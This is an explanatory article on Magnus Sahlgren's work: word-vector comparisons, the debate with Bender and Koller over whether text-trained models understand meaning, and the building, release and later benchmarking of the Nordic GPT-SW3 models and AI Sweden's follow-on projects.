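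Inverted SVD did poorly on rare words. For words with at most 728 occurrences in the billion-word corpus, it averaged 10.9, below even raw counts at 12.6. CBOW did best with 27.1, followed by PMI with 25.8 and random indexing with 23.3. This matters for anyone who tracks a live stream of text, where the interesting words are often new and therefore rare. But there were only 350 such test items, and CBOW's scores on the individual tests ranged from 0 to 78.5, so the ranking is uncertain.

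The results are also a reason to be cautious about the lexicon paper. In that paper, random indexing with weighting and exact word positions, but without the other repairs, scored 81.25% on TOEFL. Much the same method scored 61.25% here, while skip-gram dropped only from 81.25% to 76.25%. The text, the vector length and possibly λ were different, and random indexing seems to have been far more sensitive to such choices.

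### Neural language models at RISE

By the time Sahlgren was running the language group at RISE, word2vec itself was going out of date. The group turned to Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models.

A typical paper, *Semantic Re-tuning with Contrastive Tension* (2021), by Fredrik Carlsson, Sahlgren and three colleagues, deals with a problem from the thesis, how to represent a whole sentence. A Transformer's last layers specialise in predicting words, its training task, which makes them poor at showing which sentences are similar. Carlsson and his colleagues took two identical copies of a model and trained them to produce similar vectors when given the same sentence and dissimilar vectors when given different ones. The method needs no human labels, and it beat earlier unsupervised methods on standard tests of sentence similarity.

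Sahlgren was now also willing to say that such systems understand meaning. According to RISE, he explained that a model for Swedish authorities could recognise that an e-mail was about a self-employed person's tax certificate even if it never used the official term. "The AI understands the meaning behind individual expressions", he said. Other linguists were arguing that a model trained on text does not understand meaning.

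### Bender and Koller's objection

Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University made the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains the expressions of a language and I contains communicative intents. An intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an expression, and it concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Because a language model is trained only on E, Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the pairing, however much text it is given.

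In their thought experiment, two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict replies well enough to cut the cable and pose as one of the two people. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful answer.

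Bender and Koller's second example, which avoids the question of what goes on in an octopus's mind, is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say it would be unfair to ask this model for a program's output, and that expecting meaning from text alone is unfair in the same way. They also cite research on infants, who pick up the sounds of a foreign language from a person playing with them but not from a recording.

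Bender and Koller accept that a machine could learn meaning from text combined with images or interaction. Fluent output can't refute their argument, because human readers are good at finding sense in a text whether or not anyone put it there.

### "The Singleton Fallacy"

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, replied to Bender and Koller and to a related paper by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues. Their argument runs roughly like this:

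1. "Language" covers many activities, such as naming, arguing and negotiating. Following Wittgenstein, they say that these resemble each other like members of a family, with no one feature in common.
2. "Understanding" also covers many things. Suppose someone carrying heavy boxes calls out "door!" A listener may be able to use the word correctly in sentences (structural understanding), point to the door (referential), realise that the speaker wants help (social) or open it (performative). A person can have some of these abilities without the others.
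3. Language models aim at structural understanding, and they have a passable command of it.
4. Critics who say that models lack understanding have picked one kind and treated it as the only one. This is the singleton fallacy.
5. So there is no theoretical reason why structural knowledge should not count as "real" understanding.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is fair to Bender and Koller's wording, since they give a single definition of understanding, but a narrow definition is not a mistake in reasoning. In Sahlgren and Carlsson's vocabulary, Bender and Koller claim that text alone gives a model structural understanding but not the social or referential kinds. Sahlgren and Carlsson concede part of this, writing that a text-only model could not recognise a bear and would be "constrained to a purely textual reality".

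The fifth step can mean two things. If it means that structural understanding is one genuine kind of understanding among several, it follows from the other steps, and Bender and Koller could accept it by changing a word. But Sahlgren and Carlsson also make the much stronger claim that a language model could in principle reach a mastery of language similar to a person's, and distinguishing kinds of understanding does not support that claim.

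For the bigger claim they need other arguments, and their best one applies Harris's point about traces in the text to speakers' intentions. If intentions left no traces for a model to learn, people couldn't communicate either. This addresses Bender and Koller's view that the text is not enough to recover the intent. The weak point is the step from trace to cause, because different causes can leave the same trace, as in Quine's rabbit example. But Quine's linguist can see the rabbit and still can't settle what "gavagai" refers to, so if leaving reference open rules out understanding, it rules it out for people as well.

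They also let the octopus read twenty years of internet traffic, instead of one cable between two islanders, and ask whether a sensible answer about bears and sticks would still be so unlikely. Bender and Koller had put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and printed its useless answers, but current chatbots answer it easily, so they were right to doubt this. The thought experiment therefore fails as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller can still say that the advice has meaning only for the islander who reads it, but then the bear question no longer works as a test.

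Two of the other arguments are weaker. Sahlgren and Carlsson say that if understanding means recognising intents, a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables understands more than a large language model. But Bender and Koller's definition covers all the expressions of a language, and the chatbot handles only a few. Sahlgren and Carlsson also suspect that talk of intents assumes a little person inside the head who watches and decides, though they are unsure whether Bender and Koller believe this. The assumption is unnecessary, because an intention can be a state of a brain.

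The paper ends with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a complicated system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and wishes. Sahlgren and Carlsson imagine a robot doorman that sees the boxes, hears "door!" and opens the door. They say it would be odd to deny that it understood. That may be so, but the example also supports Bender and Koller, because the doorman has the cameras, goals and way to act that they said a text-only model was missing.

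Sahlgren and Carlsson put the burden of proof on their opponents by asking what a system without "real" understanding can't do with language. It is a good question, and Bender and Koller's Java example is one of the few precise attempts to answer it.

### Later arguments

Bender and Koller had noticed a gap in that example. Public code contains unit tests, which state what output a given input should produce, and a model might learn from these what programs do. They replied that such a model would be getting more than form. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a learner can recover from statements of this type. A learner can work out which expressions are equivalent if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. But if values depend on context, as with a variable in a program or "she" in a sentence,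 then for some languages no algorithm can do this. This is the firmest result on the sceptical side, though it concerns exact recovery in the worst case, which people don't manage either.

The best evidence for Harris's traces came from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So a model can reconstruct a hidden situation from form alone. Othello is an easy case, though, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a newspaper describes only a small part of the world.

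In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) goes further than Sahlgren and Carlsson. He borrows a definition from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, for whom language is everything that people say and write. On that view, a model needs only the relations of "justice" to "law", "fairness", "crime" and thousands of other words to use it correctly, and whether this amounts to human-like understanding is as irrelevant as whether a calculator knows what 1 + 2 means. But Mańczak also held that definitions must stop somewhere, so a few words have to be taken as self-evident, like axioms in mathematics. A child presumably learns those words by seeing and handling things, but Borchmann does not explain how a model trained only on text would learn them.

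## GPT-SW3 and the language team at AI Sweden

The project for Swedish government agencies that Sahlgren led at RISE began in 2019 with funding from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. According to Computer Weekly, the researchers chose the public sector because they expected it to adopt language models first. Agencies work mostly with Swedish text, while most private companies rely much more on English. The project was still running in June 2022, the date of Sahlgren's progress report in AI Sweden's *Models & Resources*.

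About a year into the project, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could attempt many tasks without separate training for each. The Swedish researchers began asking whether a small country could build something similar.

### Two answers in 2021

Sahlgren co-wrote two papers for the same Nordic conference in 2021 that favoured different approaches. One of them, *It's Basically the Same Language Anyway* (Sahlgren, Olsson and colleagues, 2021), called for researchers across the Nordic countries to build one large model together.

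Their strongest arguments were about money and data. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million, while a typical national research grant was at most about $150,000. Sweden's National Library had 104 GB of cleaned Swedish text and expected to reach about a terabyte, but Icelandic and Faroese had far less. A model trained on related languages together can apply what it learns from the larger ones to the smaller ones. They also worried that models trained mostly on English would carry American assumptions, and that outsiders couldn't inspect GPT-3.

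The environmental argument was weaker. Sahlgren and his colleagues counted 354 Nordic models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and assumed that making each one had emitted 652 kg of carbon dioxide. The total was about 230 tonnes, compared with at least 85 tonnes for GPT-3. But many models on the site are light adaptations of existing ones, which take much less energy to make, and they admitted that they didn't know how many.

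The other paper asked whether anyone needed Nordic models at all. Isbister, Carlsson and Sahlgren (2021), in *Should we Stop Training More Monolingual Models, and Simply Use Machine Translation*, collected 10,000 customer reviews in each of four languages and trained models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Some models read the original text and others read a Google translation into English. The percentages of correct answers on 2,500 test reviews per language were:

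| Model and text | Swedish | Norwegian | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native model, original text | 96.8 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| English model of the same size, translation | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| Large English model, translation | 97.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 | 94.8 |
| Large multilingual model, original text | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 95.6 |

Translating the text into English and using a large English model beat the native model in every language except Finnish, an exception Isbister and his colleagues attribute to poor translation. In Swedish the margin was only ten reviews out of 2,500. The large English model had more than three times as many parameters as the Swedish model, which did better than an English model of its own size.

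The large multilingual model needed no translation and still did better than the large English model in all four languages. That result supports training one big model on many languages, though not specifically a Nordic one. The test was also easy for translation, because even a clumsy translation usually preserves whether a review is positive or negative. Isbister and his colleagues saw no theoretical reason for other tasks to differ, but a system that has to write good Swedish would need to translate its answers back.

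According to the papers, the region had too many small single-language models. The papers differ on what should replace them, and Sahlgren's group went on to build the Nordic model.

### Building the model

On 7 December 2021, the day after it announced Sahlgren's appointment, AI Sweden presented a Swedish-only model. AI Sweden's *What's the latest with the GPT-SWE?* (2021) reports that the model had 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 106 GB of text. Training took about 8,500 GPU hours. AI Sweden did not release the model openly, mainly because it could repeat prejudices in its training text and generate harmful content.

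A larger Nordic model needed more partners. RISE stayed on, and the chip company Nvidia helped with software. WASP, a research programme funded by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, provided access to Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University. Sahlgren told Computer Weekly that the aim was to find out whether home-grown models could be useful in Sweden. "We are completely open to a negative answer," he said, since their resources might be too limited.

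*GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) describes the model and lists nine authors. Ariel Ekgren, the corresponding author, was at AI Sweden with Amaru Cuba Gyllensten, Felix Stollenwerk, Joey Öhman, Tim Isbister, Judit Casademont and Sahlgren. Evangelia Gogoulou and Fredrik Carlsson were at RISE. Sahlgren led the research and is listed last, a place that often goes to the senior researcher.

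No ready-made collection of Nordic text was large enough, so the team compiled one, the Nordic Pile. It drew on web crawls, Wikipedia, discussion forums and existing national collections, and added English text and computer code. After the team had removed poor-quality pages and duplicates, including near-duplicates, 1.2 terabytes remained. English was the largest part, so they reused some of the Nordic text and discarded some of the rest:

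| Language | Size after cleaning | Share | Share in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 314 GB | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| English | 486 GB | 40.2% | 23.4% |
| Norwegian | 140 GB | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| Danish | 131 GB | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| Icelandic | 19 GB | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Code | 115 GB | 9.5% | 6.5% |

About 60% of the Swedish data came from web crawls and another 21% from conversations. It included only 1.15 GB of books, compared with 94 GB of English books.

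Before training, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. If the list has few Icelandic entries, Icelandic words break into many short fragments, which makes them harder to learn. The team therefore used a list of 64,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-3. The training set contained about 320 billion tokens.

The team trained six models, with 126 million, 356 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 20 billion and 40 billion parameters, on up to 160 GPUs at a time. According to Computer Weekly, it had the use of about a third of Berzelius, and the largest models took two to three months each. The team began with the small models to catch mistakes before the long training runs. The first models kept changing subject mid-text, which revealed that the software had failed to mark where one document ended and the next began.

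Training used roughly 560,000 GPU hours in total, about 66 times as many as the Swedish-only model. Ekgren and colleagues estimate that this released 14.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The estimate looks too high, because at their figure of 10 grams per kilowatt-hour, each GPU would have drawn 2.6 kilowatts, several times what one uses. Either way, emissions were low mostly because Sweden's electricity is clean. Many small models trained on the same grid would have benefited just as much, so the low figure doesn't support the environmental argument from 2021.

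After this training, a model can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow requests. For instruction tuning, the team trained every size except the smallest and the largest on examples of requests with good answers. Much of this material was in English, so they used GPT-SW3 itself to translate two of the collections into Nordic languages. They also made a new set from FASS, the Swedish catalogue of medicines.

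### First results and release

The team had no suitable tests of text-generating models in the Nordic languages. Instead, they measured how well each model predicted text that it had not seen, using perplexity per character:

PPL = exp(−(1/c) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here c is the number of characters in the text, tᵢ is the i-th token and p is the probability the model gave it. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty per character was equal to that of a choice between two equally likely characters, so lower is better. Dividing by the number of characters allows a fair comparison between models whose tokens differ in length.

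On Swedish, the largest GPT-SW3 scored 1.92. GPT-NeoX, an English model with 20 billion parameters, did worse at 2.38, about the same as the smallest GPT-SW3, which is more than 150 times smaller than GPT-NeoX. This is good evidence that training on Swedish text helps. But Falcon 40B, a mostly English model trained on only about a billion tokens of Swedish, scored 2.02. The largest GPT-SW3 had only a modest lead over Falcon despite training on roughly a hundred times as much Swedish, and it did worse than Falcon in English, 1.97 to 1.82.

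The team measured the models' practical abilities only in English. Across 13 tests, the 40-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7%, between GPT-NeoX at 48.9% and GPT-3 at 51.6%. Instruction tuning raised the 6.7-billion model's average from 42.1% to 45.1% on a similar set of tests, slightly above the untuned 20-billion model. These were decent results for a model with comparatively little English training, but they did not show how useful it would be for work in Swedish.

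For the first six months or so, the team gave the models only to Nordic researchers whose applications they had checked by hand, under a licence that restricted use. They found no significant flaws or harmful effects, and in autumn 2023 they released the models openly, with permission to modify and sell them. But approved researchers are not the people most likely to misuse a model, so the trial was better suited to finding technical faults than to predicting abuse.

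Organisations that tried GPT-SW3 in a separate validation project wanted models they could adapt and run themselves, even if these were somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones. But Sahlgren told Computer Weekly that most organisations probably lacked the hardware to run such models, and that no organisation in Sweden could yet host very large models for them.

### How GPT-SW3 compares now

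In *Reading the News* (August 2026), Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann of Linköping University gave the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-SW3 a broad set of tests in Swedish. Lukas Borggren also works for the publisher Bonnier News. One of their comparison models was Llama SW3 8B, which AI Sweden had made in 2024 by continuing the pre-training of Llama 3, an open model from the American company Meta, on the Nordic Pile. Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, is a general model that was not adapted for Swedish.

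| Test | GPT-SW3 6.7B | Llama SW3 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative reviews (SweReC) | 10.44 | 79.90 | 80.19 |
| Names in text (SUC 3.0) | 26.72 | 36.02 | 66.44 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar (ScaLA) | 9.84 | 8.81 | 51.70 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiWikiQA) | 69.47 | 72.22 | 75.71 |
| Summaries (SweDN) | 30.62 | 32.23 | 35.30 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.92 | 17.02 | 58.10 |
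| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 2.05 | 5.64 | 43.68 |

The researchers tested all three the same way, putting a few solved examples in the prompt before a new question and averaging ten runs with different examples. For SweReC, ScaLA, MMLU and HellaSwag, a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

GPT-SW3 was therefore close to guessing on the reviews. In the 2021 translation study, an older and much smaller Swedish model got almost 97% on a similar task after training on 7,500 labelled reviews. The new score shows that GPT-SW3 couldn't learn the task from a handful of examples, an ability people now expect of language models. It might still do well if properly trained on the task. On reading and summarising, where the answer is a piece of text, its scores were close to those of Llama SW3.

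Borggren and colleagues also built six tests from newspaper material. GPT-SW3 scored 0.49 at sorting articles by topic, against 68.28 for Llama SW3. That comparison may be unfair, because these prompts could run to 4,096 tokens and GPT-SW3 was trained on sequences of 2,048. The review test normally uses much shorter prompts, so length probably doesn't explain GPT-SW3's low score there.

AI Sweden trained both Swedish models on the same Nordic collection, so the gap between them mostly reflects the training Meta had already done on Llama 3. This is a practical argument against training from scratch on a small budget. The Ministral results weaken the case for adaptation just as much, since a newer general-purpose model beat AI Sweden's adapted one on every test in the table.

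Adaptation can still help, though. When Borggren and his colleagues trained Ministral further on Swedish news, mixed with other text to stop it forgetting, the version that did best on facts scored 42.24 on questions about Sweden, up from 20.62. Its average on the tests in the table fell slightly, from 58.73 to 57.39. When they trained all the parameters instead, the average fell to 45.86.

GPT-SW3 also remains useful for research. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1.3-billion-parameter version as its main model in experiments on improving grammar. The model's own sentences were checked with a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, and the model was trained to prefer those that passed. After one round, the share of its texts with at least one acceptable sentence rose from 54.5% to 70.6% in Danish and from 70.4% to 88.7% in Icelandic. It scored higher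 than models about ten times its size, though by as little as 1.4 points in Danish. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues conclude that Nordic training mattered more than size here. That is plausible for grammar, but the parser used in training also scored this comparison.

### From building to adapting

Ekgren and colleagues conceded that big companies' models handled the Nordic languages reasonably well, and often better than their own. They defended a native model on other grounds, such as control over the data and full access for Nordic researchers. They presented their paper at a conference that ended on 25 May 2024, and AI Sweden (2024) announced a new strategy two days later.

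Sahlgren said AI Sweden would join European partners to build large open models from scratch, and would also quickly adapt other developers' open models for Swedish users. Llama SW3 was one of the first four adapted models it released. Another, Tyr, merged a Swedish version of a Mistral model with an English legal model to answer basic legal questions in Swedish, although nobody had trained it specifically on Swedish law. Sahlgren credited GPT-SW3 with giving the team the data and expertise for this work. Judging by the later tests, the data and expertise have lasted better than the model.

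The main project on the first path is OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European companies, universities and computing centres that is building open models for all the official EU languages. It runs until January 2028. AI Sweden coordinates the work on tokenisers and on the later training that teaches the models to follow instructions. According to AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers* (2025), the project received 10 million GPU hours, about 18 times what GPT-SW3 used. "No single actor can match the resources required to train models of this size," Sahlgren said.

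In AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026), the project's coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, says that finding more computing power for the final models remains a major challenge. The first models were due in autumn 2026. To make up for the shortage of training text in smaller languages, Sahlgren's team has been translating good English material into Swedish, Icelandic and other languages. The 2021 paper had proposed the reverse, translating Swedish into English before giving it to the model.

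Sweden's newest national project, SE.LLMA, also builds on existing models. It will adapt open European models over two years, starting with a small one, according to WASP's *SE.LLMA*. The government and the Wallenberg foundation launched the project in February 2026, and WASP researchers run it. WASP's *New initiative aims to give Sweden its own large-scale AI language model* (2026) reports funding of up to 30 million kronor, which may rise to 40 million. Sara Mazur, who heads the foundation, hoped to finish most of the training during 2026, according to The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026).

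SE.LLMA is distinctive because Swedish authors, publishers and news media have agreed to contribute edited text to it. The project is working on licences that would pay them fairly. Their text addresses the shortage of Swedish books in the Nordic Pile, and the gain in knowledge of Swedish facts from news text suggests that such material can help. But the text will stay within the project, so other developers can't reuse it.

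### Openness and risk

Sahlgren has come to expect more of an open model. In 2021 he and his co-authors mainly wanted researchers to have access to the model. In AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025), he said that running a model on one's own servers protects sensitive data, but that some users also need to know what text it learned from and how it was trained, partly so that they can trust it to fit European values.

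Access to a model and knowledge of its training solve different problems. Anyone who has downloaded Llama 3 can keep using it whatever Meta does next, which removes much of the dependence that worries Swedish officials. But Meta hasn't published the training text, so AI Sweden's adaptation of the model doesn't meet Sahlgren's stricter standard. OpenEuroLLM is meant to meet it. Even then, a list of training texts can help a buyer check for copyright problems or obvious gaps, but someone still has to test how the model behaves.

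Sahlgren's clearest signed statement on the dangers of AI is the closing note of the GPT-SW3 paper, in the version from May 2024. The nine authors call the debate about apocalyptic risks from language models "poorly nuanced and greatly exaggerated". They think it is more realistic to worry that a few companies will gather power and capital, and that people will expect too much of models they can't examine. They want regulators and funders to support open models for smaller languages instead of hindering them.

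The note is only a few sentences long and gives no argument against the apocalyptic risks. Concentrated power may well be a serious problem, but that doesn't make other dangers smaller. The case for open national models as a counterweight is stronger, but it depends on those models being good enough for people to choose them.

### Sahlgren's position since 2025

In August 2025, AI Sweden appointed Nina Ökvist head of the language team, with responsibility for its staff (AI Sweden, 2025). She is an engineer who had spent most of her career in government agencies. Sahlgren remained head of research and still had that title in AI Sweden's news of 5 November and 18 December.

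By April 2026, AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM* listed Jonas Lind as head of research. On 30 May 2026, the team list in AI Sweden's *Language technologies (NLU)* showed Lind in the same post and listed Sahlgren as "on leave", without giving a reason.
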